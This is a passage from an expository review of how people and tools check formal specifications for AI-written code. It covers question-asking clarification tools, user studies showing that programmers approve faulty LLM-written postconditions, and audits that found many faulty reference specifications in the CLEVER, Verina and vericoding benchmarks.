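Again, no real users took part. The answers came from a specification that an expert had accepted, so every answer was correct. The researchers also added the experts' specifications to the candidates so that a good one was always available. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to produce an acceptable specification for 31 of the 218 requirements (14.2 percent), even after 1,000 attempts.

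### When no candidate is right

For those 31 requirements, even a user who answered every question correctly would not have got an acceptable specification from the model's candidates. TiCoder has the same limit, since even GPT-4-32k's 100 programs included a correct one for only 87 percent of the MBPP exercises. Samples from one model often share a misreading. For example, if all eight shared-elements programs return each value once, every test about [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] has a split score of 0.

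TiCoder may still ask about such a test if it has questions left. A user who wants [2,2] would reject [2], which would remove all eight programs and show that none was right. But the score ranks that test no higher than any other on which the programs agree.

A wrong candidate can also survive because the user has only rejected the results of other candidates. Suppose the user wants to leave out values that occur more than once in either list, so the right result is []. They reject [2,2], and the tool keeps the programs that return [2]. Asking whether [2] is right would expose the mistake. Whenever the earlier answers only ruled results out, it is worth asking the user to confirm what the surviving candidates return. Prasad and colleagues report that PICK also helps users notice when none of the candidates matches what they meant.

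Another reply is to generate candidates from the different readings of a sentence, which can include one that a language model would rarely choose. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, argue that translating a sentence into a single formula is unreliable because the sentence's structure may be ambiguous.

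Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, generate the candidates without a language model. Their tool lists every temporal formula up to a certain size, sometimes millions of them, and keeps those that fit the user's answers. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. A candidate that only requires a delivery at some point after each pickup allows the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver". When the user rejects this trace, the tool discards the candidate.

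With a simulated user, the method found all 36 target formulas when it compared every rival formula. It took an average of 6.2 questions after an initial sample of ten traces, so a user would judge about 16 traces for each target formula. The candidates always include the right formula if it is within the size limit. But the time and memory needed grow with the number of candidates, so the method is limited to short formulas.

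Roy and Huang's procedure can also finish by testing the result on fresh traces, whether or not the candidates disagree about them. This directly guards against errors that all the candidates share. As with broken programs, though, it takes hundreds of independent traces without a failure to show that errors are rare.

### Wrong answers and tired users

In the user study, one test required the smallest number missing from [1,2,4,6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

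A wrong answer does lasting damage because it removes the right candidate, and later questions can't bring it back. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the right candidate survives falls quickly:

| Questions | User is right 95% of the time | User is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 11 | 57% | 31% |

Simulations leave this effect out, so they make extra questions look more useful than they are. In the 2022 experiment, the fifth question could only help. With real users, a correct answer to it might add about three points, but a wrong one might ruin the result.

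Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question, so that they don't have to guess. A tool can also repeat a doubtful question later, or lower a candidate's rank after a conflicting answer instead of discarding it. Repeating a question helps with slips, such as clicking the wrong button, but someone who overlooked that the count starts from 0 would probably write 3 again.

More checks mean more questions, and Prasad and colleagues warn that many questions, even simple ones, can exhaust people and lead to errors. Answering two questions reduced the mental load in TiCoder's study, but that is weak evidence about the effect of answering several hundred. The ARTEMIS experiment had 121 ventilator requirements, so at an average of five traces each, one person would have to judge 605 traces.

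A question in words can settle more inputs than an example can. The answer to "Should a repeated value appear once, or as often as it occurs in both lists?" settles an unlimited number of inputs, whereas the example [2,2] settles only one, and the candidates may still differ on the rest. But users may misunderstand the words, so it is safer to show an example beside each option.

### Users who haven't decided

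All of these methods assume that the answer reflects what the user already wanted, but a user who had never thought about repeats decides only when they see [2,2].

The answer is still useful, because software requirements are partly decisions. A user who sees the consequences and picks one settles the question as firmly as a user who knew all along. Prasad and colleagues say one advantage of PICK is that users learn where they have been unclear. The specification then matches what the user wants now, even though they hadn't yet decided this point when they typed the request.

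A new intention may depend on how the tool asks. A user with no opinion might approve whichever of [2] and [2,2] they see first. The missing-number task suggests that this risk is real, because people responded differently depending on whether they saw an output or had to supply one, even though the task description settled the right answer. The form of the question could have even more influence when nothing settles the answer.

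Showing both results side by side, with a short explanation of each, would reduce this risk. The options should include both "either is fine" and "I don't know", because they lead to different specifications. If either result is fine, the specification should admit both. If the user doesn't know, the tool should leave the point open and ask again when the user has seen more of the program. TiCoder's "undefined" fits neither case, because it means the function needn't handle the input.

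None of the experiments so far can measure how often people change their answers about the same case. A reference program has a fixed answer for every input it can handle, and the 15 participants worked from fixed task descriptions. A suitable study would start with people's own requests and ask them about the same case on different days and in different forms.

### Asking where a mistake would do the most harm

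TiCoder and ARTEMIS both aim for questions that split the candidates evenly, which keeps the number of questions low but treats every disagreement as equally important. If users will answer only a few questions, it makes more sense to ask about the mistakes that would harm them most.

Suppose that four of eight shared-elements candidates sort the result and four don't. Seven return each shared value once, and one matches item by item. Suppose also that a wrong order would cost the user a minute, while the wrong treatment of repeats would cost an hour. If the tool doesn't ask, it follows the majority, or picks at random when there is a tie. The expected cost of not asking is the chance that this choice is wrong, multiplied by the harm:

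| Question | Split score | Chance of being wrong | Harm if wrong | Expected cost of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order matter? | 1 | 1/2 | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes |
| Do repeats count? | 0.14 | 1/8 | 60 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

A tool that chooses questions by split score asks about order first, while one that uses expected cost asks about repeats. If each answer takes the user a minute, the question about order isn't worth asking, because on average it takes more time than it saves.

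The calculation needs estimates of harm, which can be rough but must come from the user or someone who knows the application. For the ventilator, an engineer could mark the requirements that affect a patient's breathing and have the tool ask about those first.

The chance of being wrong is harder to estimate because the share of candidates with a given reading reflects how often the model produces it, which may differ from how often users want it. If all eight candidates return each shared value once, the formula gives zero expected harm from not asking about repeats, even for a user who is counting coins and needs the repeats kept. When a mistake would be serious, a tool should therefore ask about a fixed list of cases, such as repeated values and empty lists, even if the candidates agree.

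## How well people judge specifications put before them

A user can read the specification and approve or reject it, instead of answering questions about examples. Several proposals for checking AI-written code rely on this kind of review, because a postcondition is shorter than the code and should be easier to review. Kaufman and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can make this judgment.

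Researchers recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, and took 26 functions from HumanEval. Each function had a description, working code and two postconditions, one correct and one incorrect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the postconditions for experiments by Endres and colleagues. In an online survey, each participant saw ten functions, each with one of its postconditions and usually a comment explaining it. Participants had to assume the code was right and decide whether the postcondition described its behaviour. They also rated how completely it did so and how confident they were.

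A postcondition counted as incorrect only if it was too strong, meaning it rejected a correct output. One whose only fault was being too weak counted as correct, and the completeness rating was meant to detect that fault.

Participants recognized 73.9 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the postcondition was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds to approve one. Approving a correct postcondition took 103 seconds, so a quick approval is not a useful sign of a mistake.

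Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. The completeness ratings rose with the share of bugs a postcondition could detect, but the correlation was only 0.18. Averaged over many people, such ratings may separate strong postconditions from weak ones, but one person's rating of one postcondition is of very little use to a tool.

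### Two postconditions for the shared elements

One of the 26 functions finds the shared elements of two lists. Its description asks for "sorted unique common elements", so it settles both the order and the treatment of repeats. In words, the two postconditions were:

```
correct:    every element of r is in both a and b,
            and r is sorted and has no repeats

incorrect:  r equals the sorted list of those elements of a
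            that are in b and occur exactly once in r
```

The second postcondition looks as if it removes repeats, but it only counts how often a value occurs in the result. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the right result is [2]. The postcondition keeps both 2s from the first list, because 2 is in the second list and occurs once in [2]. It then compares [2] with [2,2] and rejects the right result. Only 10 percent of the participants who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the first one called it correct.

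The postcondition counted as correct is GPT-4's Dafny postcondition with a sorting requirement added, so an empty list still satisfies it. An empty list also satisfies the incorrect postcondition. So about nine in ten people in each group approved a postcondition that would accept a program that always returns an empty list. Some of them may have noticed the gap and given a low score for completeness.

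This function had the most lopsided results of the 26, though only about 14 people on average saw each postcondition in the study. A function about matching parentheses showed the opposite pattern, with 82 percent catching the incorrect postcondition but only 18 percent recognizing the correct one. The overall averages therefore don't show how much results varied between items.

### Explanations in plain English

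Each postcondition appeared in five versions, one without a comment and four with different comments. One comment matched the postcondition's meaning exactly, one was stricter, one was looser, and one was stricter in some ways and looser in others. For example, the looser comment on the correct shared-elements postcondition left out the rule against repeats.

Kaufman and colleagues preregistered the prediction that comments would help, but even exact comments made no significant difference to accuracy compared with no comment. People who saw a looser comment were significantly less accurate than people who saw an exact one. They were right 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent for people who saw no comment, but were more confident (4.25 against 3.99).

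A perfect back-translation would produce an exact comment, so these results are evidence against expecting users to catch more errors when they see a translation beside the formula. An incomplete translation could make things worse, and a translator that summarizes a long formula is likely to leave something out. The study doesn't cover users who see only the translation and compare it with their own request, as the judge in claimcheck does.

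### How reviewers reach a verdict

To find out how people decide, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged postconditions for five of the functions. They heard five strategies:

- comparing each clause of the postcondition with the description or the code
- tracing how data flows through the postcondition
- trying an example that the postcondition accepts
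- trying an example that the postcondition wrongly rejects
- going by intuition

On the easier items, participants often compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause. One participant immediately noticed that a postcondition didn't require all the inputs to be integers. The incorrect shared-elements postcondition is harder to check this way because each of its parts resembles something in the description, such as sorting, membership in both lists, or a count of one.

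Participants judged a postcondition wrong in 29 cases. In 18 of these, the participant had worked out an example that the postcondition should accept but rejects. In 14 of those 18, the participant already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it, so someone who suspects nothing may never look for one.

Participants used intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments and got seven of those wrong, compared with four of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when an item is hard, so it isn't clear that intuition caused the errors.

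Overall, the ten people were right in 39 of 50 judgments, or 78 percent. The survey results imply about 56 percent for the same five functions and the same mix of correct and incorrect postconditions. Having to explain themselves may have made the ten more careful, and that requirement would be easy to copy. But ten people are too few to be sure, and all of them had exact comments.

### What an approval is worth

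Suppose that a share p of a model's specifications is right, and that reviewers perform as they did in the survey. They approve 73.9 percent of the right specifications and 51.0 percent of the wrong ones. The chance that an approved specification is right is then

```
0.739 p / (0.739 p + 0.510 (1 - p))
```

| Share right before review | Right, if approved | Right, if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 68% |
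| 50% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 27% | 12% |

If 80 of 100 specifications are right, the reviewer approves 59 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, and rejects the other 21 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Review removes half of the errors but also about a quarter of the right specifications, and most of the specifications it rejects are right.

Adding reviewers increases confidence in a specification slowly. If reviewers approve 73.9 percent of right specifications and 51.0 percent of wrong ones, each approval multiplies the odds that a specification is right by about 1.45. If their errors were independent, it would take eight unanimous approvals to raise the probability that it is right from 50 to 95 percent, and only 9 percent of right specifications would get all eight. But their errors are not independent. When nine people in ten approve the same faulty postcondition, a second reviewer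 will usually approve it too.

"Right" in this calculation means only that the specification is not too strong. The survey has no comparable rates for specifications that are too weak, so an approval may be even less reliable evidence that a specification is neither too strong nor too weak. The rates could also depend on what reviewers expect. About half of the postconditions in the survey were incorrect, and someone who has seen fifty good specifications in a row may approve the next one more readily.

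The models that wrote the postconditions date from 2023. Kaufman and colleagues expect the result to carry over to newer models because their study tested people. That is plausible, but newer models make different mistakes, which may be easier or harder to see. The functions were also short, and each needed only one assertion. Longer code would probably make the task harder.

The participants were also judging someone else's intention, as recorded in a description and in code they knew to be right. A user reviewing a specification of their own request has no such code to compare it with, but they know things the request leaves out, such as whether they are counting coins. The survey can't show which of these differences matters more.

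### Rules for a game of capture the flag

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which weak specifications were the main difficulty. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers and time limits to temporal logic, so a formula can state, for example, that a robot stays at least two squares from an opponent for the first ten steps.

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and researchers from formal methods groups. Each judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red player, and red players never move. For each map and specification, participants chose one of three answers:

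1. Every plan that meets the specification wins the game.
2. No plan can meet the specification.
3. Some plans meet the specification but lose.

The second answer describes a contradiction, which a solver could often find. The third describes a specification that is too weak.

Participants earned money for each right answer, but they averaged only 13.6 out of 30, or 45 percent. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who called every specification valid would have scored about 50 percent. Most answers about valid specifications were right, but most answers about specifications that allowed blue to lose were wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. To approve a specification correctly, they needed to consider every plan it allows.

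Thirteen participants described themselves as familiar with formal methods. Familiarity correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28), but these participants were equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. An older study of computer scientists trained in the notation Z, cited by Siu and colleagues, also found that years of experience with formal methods best predicted accuracy. General programming experience made no detectable difference in the survey by Kaufman and colleagues. These findings are compatible if practice with formal specifications helps a little and practice with ordinary code doesn't.

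Siu and colleagues also presented the specifications in three formats, as formulas, indented English, and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. This agrees with the result for exact comments in Python and suggests that unfamiliar symbols are only part of the problem, since the English version had none.

Siu told MIT News that the rules amounted to no more than a paragraph of text, much shorter than the rules for any real system. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), used active learning, in which people work through problems themselves. People still found the logic tricky, "even when showing your work", in the words of the paper's full title.

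### High ratings for incomplete specifications

Some researchers ask people for ratings instead of verdicts. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SpecSyn* to evaluate a tool that writes specifications for existing C programs. Their 17 raters were graduate students trained in the specification language. For each of 14 functions, they scored five specifications from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. Four came from tools, and the fifth was a reference specification.

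| Source | Helps to understand the program | Captures the intended functionality | Reference statements matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
| Reference | 3.99 | 3.95 | all, by definition |

The last column comes from a separate test on 50 programs, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. It gives the share of statements in the reference specifications that a verifier could prove equivalent to the tool's output.

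The raters clearly separated the two weakest tools from the rest. Their ratings of the top three sources did not differ significantly, even though one of these, SpecGen, missed 40 percent of the reference statements in the separate test. This gap may have been smaller on the 14 functions they rated, because Ma and colleagues chose functions for which every tool had produced a specification. Even so, a high average rating does not rule out large omissions.

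Ratings like these measure whether a specification seems clear and complete, but not whether readers would notice a missing case, since they didn't have to find one. The people who approved the faulty shared-elements postcondition would presumably have rated it well too, and the researchers who labelled GPT-4's version "strong" had also missed its gap. To measure how well raters detect errors, a study would need to give them specifications with known faults and count how many they find.

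### Examples instead of formulas

If people have trouble considering everything that a formula allows, they might do better with one case at a time. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, gathered some relevant evidence on linear temporal logic. They set three kinds of task: explaining a formula in English, writing a formula for an English sentence, and deciding whether a given trace satisfies a formula. After a first round in which 90 students helped to produce the questions, they tested three groups:

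| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sentence to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Formula and trace | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The figures in the last row are calculated from the 82 errors that Greenman and colleagues classified in 728 answers. People made the fewest mistakes on traces, partly because those questions were yes-or-no. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still guess right half the time, so the share who didn't know may be nearly twice the share who answered wrong. For the first group, that would be about 25 percent, close to the error rate for explaining formulas.

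About half of the errors on traces came from one misreading of "until". In this logic, "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually. Many people accepted a trace in which red stays on forever and green never comes on, as the everyday meaning of "until" might allow. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace answers and found that people had more trouble with traces that violated the formula, which suggests the same bias they had seen in their own experiment.

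Researchers made mistakes as well. To express that the red light is on in exactly one state, several people, including two who worked in formal methods, wrote:

```
eventually (Red and next always not Red)
```

This formula requires only that there be a last time the red light is on, so the light can go on and off repeatedly before then. In later surveys, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues again found mistakes among experts, including mistakes about a version of the logic for traces that end (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, 2024).

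A trace in which red goes "on, off, on, off" and then stays off would expose the mistake in the formula above. A user wouldn't have to read the formula, only to remember that they wanted red on once. The trace task that Greenman and colleagues set was harder, because people had to work out what a formula meant and apply it to a trace. Their results therefore don't measure how well people compare a trace with what they wanted, the skill that tools such as ARTEMIS depend on.

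The TiCoder and PICK experiments provide the closest evidence on that skill. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because neither covered contracts for ordinary functions or compared reading such contracts with judging examples of them.

A fair comparison would have to include the tool that picks the examples, because users can't judge an example they never see. Suppose the tool finds an example that exposes the fault for 60 percent of wrong specifications, and users judge such examples correctly 90 percent of the time. Together they would catch 54 percent of wrong specifications, only slightly more than the 49 percent that the Python programmers caught by reading. Showing more examples would raise that figure but also cause more false alarms. A user who judges each example of a correct specification correctly 95 percent of the time will approve all of them 77 percent of the time if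 there are five, and 60 percent of the time if there are ten.

The missing experiment would start with people's own requests and contracts with known faults, some too strong and some too weak. One group would read the contracts, another would judge examples, and a third would do both, all with the same time limit. Siu and colleagues recommended the third arrangement in 2023, with example runs shown beside a specification. This would have helped with the shared-elements postcondition if the example had shown the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] with the result [2], and noted that the postcondition rejects that result.

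## Errors found in specifications that had been accepted

The programmers in those experiments spent a minute or two on each postcondition. People who build benchmarks, the sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, take more care. They write and review a reference specification for each task, then publish it as the right answer. Several audits have since found errors in these references.

### Scoring a specification against a reference

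*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides reference specifications in Lean for 161 of the 164 HumanEval exercises. Each took about 25 minutes to write, plus 15 minutes for the annotators to review each other's work. The test gives a model the English description but not the reference. The model must write its own specification and prove in Lean that it is equivalent to the reference.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a collection of 189 Lean tasks, split equivalence into separate implications. Let P and Q be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P' and Q' the model's:

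```
for every x:     P(x)   ==>  P'(x)                   precondition not too strict
for every x:     P'(x)  ==>  P(x)                    precondition not too loose
for every x, y:  P(x) and Q(x, y)   ==>  Q'(x, y)    postcondition not too strong
for every x, y:  P(x) and Q'(x, y)  ==>  Q(x, y)     postcondition not too weak
```

One of their tasks is to remove the element at position k from an array s. Positions count from 0, so the reference requires k < |s|. If a model writes k < |s| - 1, the condition breaks the first line because it excludes the last position. If the model writes k < |s| + 1, the condition breaks the second line because it allows k = 5 for an array of five elements.

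Both directions are necessary. GPT-4's postcondition for the shared-elements task follows from a correct reference, so it would satisfy the third line, but it fails the fourth because it accepts the empty list.

In Verina, a language model first tries to prove each implication. If it fails, the evaluation software runs the task's tests and may conclude only that the implication "might hold". CLEVER requires a proof, but as Nair and colleagues note, failing to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ.

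Checking a model's specification against a reference is possible only after someone has written the reference, and a user who already had a correct formal specification wouldn't need the model's. References are therefore useful for comparing models, but an error in a reference makes the comparison wrong.

### Half of the references in CLEVER

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER with three coding agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5:

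1. An agent wrote a specification from the English description.
2. A fresh copy of the agent tried to prove it equivalent to the reference.
3. If the agent decided that no proof was possible, it had to give a reason. Either one of the specifications was wrong, or both were defensible readings of the description.

In the first run, Claude proved 59 of its 161 specifications equivalent to the reference and ran out of time on four. It judged the reference wrong in 66 cases, its own specification wrong in nine and both wrong in one. In the other 22, it judged both readings defensible.

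After further runs, Sosso and colleagues sent a list of 80 faulty references to the CLEVER team, who reviewed and accepted every finding. The other two models had not been used to make the list. Between them, they flagged the reference as the problem in 77 of 81 faulty exercises (the 80 on the list and one with a faulty helper function). GPT-5.4 also flagged eight references that had passed the audit.

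The agents' own specifications have had less scrutiny. In the first run, Claude's agent counted 147 of the 161 as valid, but this is its own judgment. Sosso and colleagues inspected the agent's work, while the CLEVER team confirmed only the findings about its benchmark.

### A reference that always accepts "false"

Exercise 72 asks for a function that returns true exactly when a list q is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions, and its elements add up to at most w. The reference has four clauses, where r is the result:

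```
r  ==>  q is a palindrome
r  ==>  sum(q) <= w
not (q is a palindrome)  ==>  not r
not (sum(q) <= w)        ==>  not r
```

The last two clauses repeat the first two, because "if A then B" means the same as "if not B then not A". All four limit when the result may be true, but none requires it to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies the reference specification. For the list [1,2,1] and the limit 10, for example, the specification accepts false even though the right answer is true.

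Thakur and colleagues gave this specification as an example of good style. They contrasted it with a simpler version, which required r to be true exactly when both conditions hold. The simpler version was correct, but a model could copy it straight into a program, which they wanted to prevent. The version with implications omits one direction of the equivalence, as GPT-4's shared-elements postcondition did.

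Several checks would have exposed the error. A redundancy check would have flagged the repeated clauses, though a person would still have had to realize that something else was missing. A search for trivial programs that the specification accepts would have found the one that always returns false. A single test would also have exposed the error by changing a correct answer from true to false and checking whether the reference rejected it.

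### Slips in notation and misread tasks

Sosso and colleagues attribute faults in 48 of the 80 references to slips in using Lean. Twelve references have errors in the grouping of symbols. Exercise 88, for instance, has one rule for when a certain sum is odd and another for when it is even. Let A stand for "the sum is odd" and C for "the sum is even", and let B and D be what each rule requires. Leaving out the brackets changes the meaning like this:

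```
intended:           (A ==> B) and (C ==> D)
written:            A ==> B and C ==> D
how Lean reads it:  A ==> ((B and C) ==> D)
```

Lean groups "and" before the arrow, much as arithmetic groups multiplication before addition. The formula therefore restricts the result only when the sum is both odd and even, which is impossible, so it allows any result. A solver could find this error by checking whether the postcondition is always true, which requires no information about the exercise.

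The most common type of error, found in 15 references, is confusing "and" with "if". In exercise 49, the result is a remainder after division by p, which makes sense only if p is positive. The reference should say "if p > 0, then ...", but it says "p > 0 and ...", which no result can satisfy when p is 0. CLEVER requires a program to meet its specification on every input, so this specification is unrealizable and nobody can prove any program correct against it.

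Another 21 references describe the wrong task. Exercise 47 asks for the median of a list. With an even number of elements, the median is the average of the two middle values, but the reference requires the average of the smallest and largest:

| List | Median | What the reference requires |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3,4] | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| [1,2,3,10] | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The formula is neither contradictory nor trivial, so it would pass the logical checks. An example would expose the error only if the numbers were unevenly spaced. A careful translation into English should also reveal it, because "the average of the smallest and largest" doesn't sound like a median.

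Other references need other checks:

| Exercise | Fault in the reference | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | two clauses contradict each other about the result's length | realizability |
| 89 | shifts in the wrong direction, so it decrypts instead of encrypting | one right output |
| 93 | missing brackets let a program return its input unchanged | a trivial program |
| 94 | selects the smallest prime instead of the largest | a right output for a list with two different primes |

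Claude's specifications had a different pattern of errors. Sosso and colleagues found only two notational faults in them. Most of the other faults were missing requirements or mistakes about the task. The solver checks that would catch many of the human slips may therefore help less with model-written specifications, and checks that use wrong outputs and broken programs may matter more. General guidelines for writing specifications also helped, reducing the number of its own specifications that Claude blamed from ten to two.

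### Proofs that succeed against a faulty reference

Trying to write a program for a faulty reference did not always reveal the fault. In this part of the audit, the agents read the reference, wrote a program and attempted a proof. If the reference contradicted itself, they failed and usually reported why. But Claude produced a program with a complete proof for 34 of the 81 faulty exercises, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24.

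Proofs succeeded more often when the fault made the reference weaker. Claude proved a program for 13 of the 17 exercises with such faults and for 21 of the other 64. The split is approximate because Sosso and colleagues inferred the direction of each fault from its type. A program can also satisfy a reference that describes the wrong task. For exercise 89, an agent that reads the reference can write a program that decrypts, and the proof will succeed.

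Attempts to prove programs correct led Claude to report 44 of the 81 faults. Writing a second specification and comparing it with the first exposed most of the rest. This supports writing a second specification independently as a way to find errors, at least when an agent then works out which of the two is wrong.

### One reference for a request with several readings

A valid specification can still fail to match a sound reference. For 77 of the 80 exercises without a fault in the reference or its helpers, Claude's first two runs produced a specification that the agent considered valid, but the agent proved equivalence to the reference for only 61. In 13 exercises, none of Claude's specifications matched the reference, though both readings were reasonable according to the audit. In exercise 30, for example, Claude required the result to keep the order of the input, while the reference ignored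 order.

Exercise 32 is to find a root of a polynomial, a value at which the polynomial equals zero. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact root. The reference accepts an approximate one, because some polynomials have no root that the required number type can represent exactly. The description doesn't mention approximation or how close the answer should be, so a model could match the reference only by guessing.

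Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the 105 exercises on which its second run had not succeeded. It wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched a reference, covering 11 exercises. Most of the 105 exercises had faulty references, which limited the possible matches. But even on exercises with sound references, the number of successes rose only from 61 to 65.

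The shared-elements request would cause the same problem. If the reference required [2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the benchmark would mark item-by-item matching as wrong, although the request allows it. A longer description can prevent this. Ye and colleagues rewrote short task descriptions for Verina, where the median length is now 110 words. The added detail makes the scores more meaningful, but users seldom write such detailed requests.

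Equivalence can also hold for a bad reason. CLEVER compares two specifications, S1 and S2, by the programs that meet them:

```
for every program f:
    (f meets S1 on every input)  <==>  (f meets S2 on every input)
```

If each specification has some input for which it accepts no output, no program meets either of them, and the statement that they are equivalent is true even if they disagree about every other input. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind, in exercises 67 and 160. Comparing the specifications on each input and output separately, as Verina's four implications do, avoids the problem.

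### Specifications that a model translated

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean for *A benchmark for vericoding*. They use "vericoding" to mean having a model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. To get more tasks, they had language models translate existing specifications from one language to another. A model then compared each translation with its source, partly to catch postconditions that had turned into "true".

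The researchers also read a random sample of the tasks that a model had solved, five for each language and source. Roughly 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations. Some of the weaknesses were already in the human-written originals, and others arose in translation. For example, some Verus specifications for arithmetic on very large numbers no longer matched the Dafny versions.

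These percentages come from a small sample. The benchmark has 25 combinations of language and source, so the researchers read at most 125 solutions. If these were a simple random sample, the uncertainty from chance alone would span about 5 to 15 percent for the weak specifications and 10 to 22 percent for the poor translations.

The sample also doesn't represent the whole benchmark. It includes only tasks that a model had solved, so it probably overrepresents weak specifications, which are easier to satisfy. It can't include contradictory specifications, because no program satisfies them. A source with 62 tasks contributed as many solutions as FVAPPS, which has about 4,000. A language model wrote the FVAPPS specifications, and Bursuc and colleagues describe them as weaker than the rest.

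Bursuc and colleagues point out that a faulty specification is still a valid task, though not the one its author intended. Accepting such tasks is reasonable when testing whether models can write proofs, but someone who wanted to use the resulting program would get a correct proof of the wrong property.

Errors can also spread through reuse. The vericoding benchmark includes the references from CLEVER and Verina, with most of Verina's translated into Dafny and Verus. Verina took 49 tasks from a Dafny collection and 59 from the one Sun and colleagues built for Clover. The imported tasks were inspected and corrected, but any mistake missed in that process could now exist in three languages.

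### The number of errors depends on how people look

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive audit of both Lean benchmarks. It used property-based testing, in which a program generates many inputs and looks for one that violates a stated property. The properties concerned the precondition, the postcondition and whether the postcondition allows more than one output. On a laptop, the tests found 18 problems in CLEVER and 13 in Verina within a day. Finding the 13 took nine minutes, whereas searching for equivalence proofs with Aristotle, an automated theorem prover, took about eight hours. Aristotle's results brought the Verina total to 16.

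Sosso and colleagues had also run an early experiment in which provers received the reference specifications and programs but no English descriptions. The results of the three audits were:

| Method | Problems in CLEVER | Problems in Verina |
|---|---|---|
| trying to prove the reference programs correct | 17 of 49 | 6 of 189 |
| property-based testing, plus a prover for Verina | 18 of 161 | 16 of 189 |
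| writing a new specification and comparing | 80 of 161 | not tried |

Some of the problems in the first two rows are faults in the accompanying programs, not in the specifications. Even so, the agents found far more problems than the tests did in the same benchmark, 80 compared with 18. Of the 18, 16 were postconditions that were too weak, so the tests caught few of the contradictions and misreadings that the agents found. The tests used the benchmark's own examples, so they can miss a fault that affects only other inputs.

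The more thorough method costs more. Claude's proof attempts, which covered both programs and specifications, cost $2.26 each on average. That is a small expense for a reference that other researchers will use for years, but it adds up for a tool that checks every function a model writes.

Each count is a minimum. At least two of Verina's authors had reviewed every task, and each reference specification accepted all the right outputs in its tests and rejected the wrong ones. Testing and the prover together still found 16 problems in 189 tasks, or 8.5 percent. Verina's true error rate could be much higher, because nobody has published an audit of it using the method that found 80 problems in CLEVER.

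Verina may also have fewer errors. It tested its references on examples, with a median of five correct outputs and 12 examples that violate the precondition or postcondition. Thakur and colleagues wrote CLEVER's references in a form that Lean can't evaluate directly, to stop models from copying them. That made it harder to catch mistakes by running the references on examples.

Neither benchmark gives an error rate for specifications in working software. Sosso and colleagues chose CLEVER for the full audit after their early experiment had found errors in it. The tasks are also short exercises, and no other program depends on the functions. In a larger verified project, a verifier uses a function's contract to prove the code that calls it, so a weak postcondition can make the caller's proof fail and prompt someone to examine it. But specifications for real systems are also longer and depend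 on one another, which leaves more room for mistakes. The audits still show that errors of every kind discussed so far get past skilled authors and reviewers.

### Corrections that don't reach every copy

Verina has dealt with 15 of the 16 problems, and the last was still under review when the testers published. CLEVER is putting the corrections from the larger audit into its next release.

However, old versions remain in use after a correction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of theorem-proving benchmarks in Lean, reports that adapted copies and corrected re-releases keep multiplying, and that papers rarely record which version they used. The audit therefore had to list the exact source of every version it examined. For one copy of miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics, it covers both the current files and a version from November 2023 that predates later fixes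 to the statements. A model tested on an old version can lose points for disagreeing with a reference that has since been corrected.
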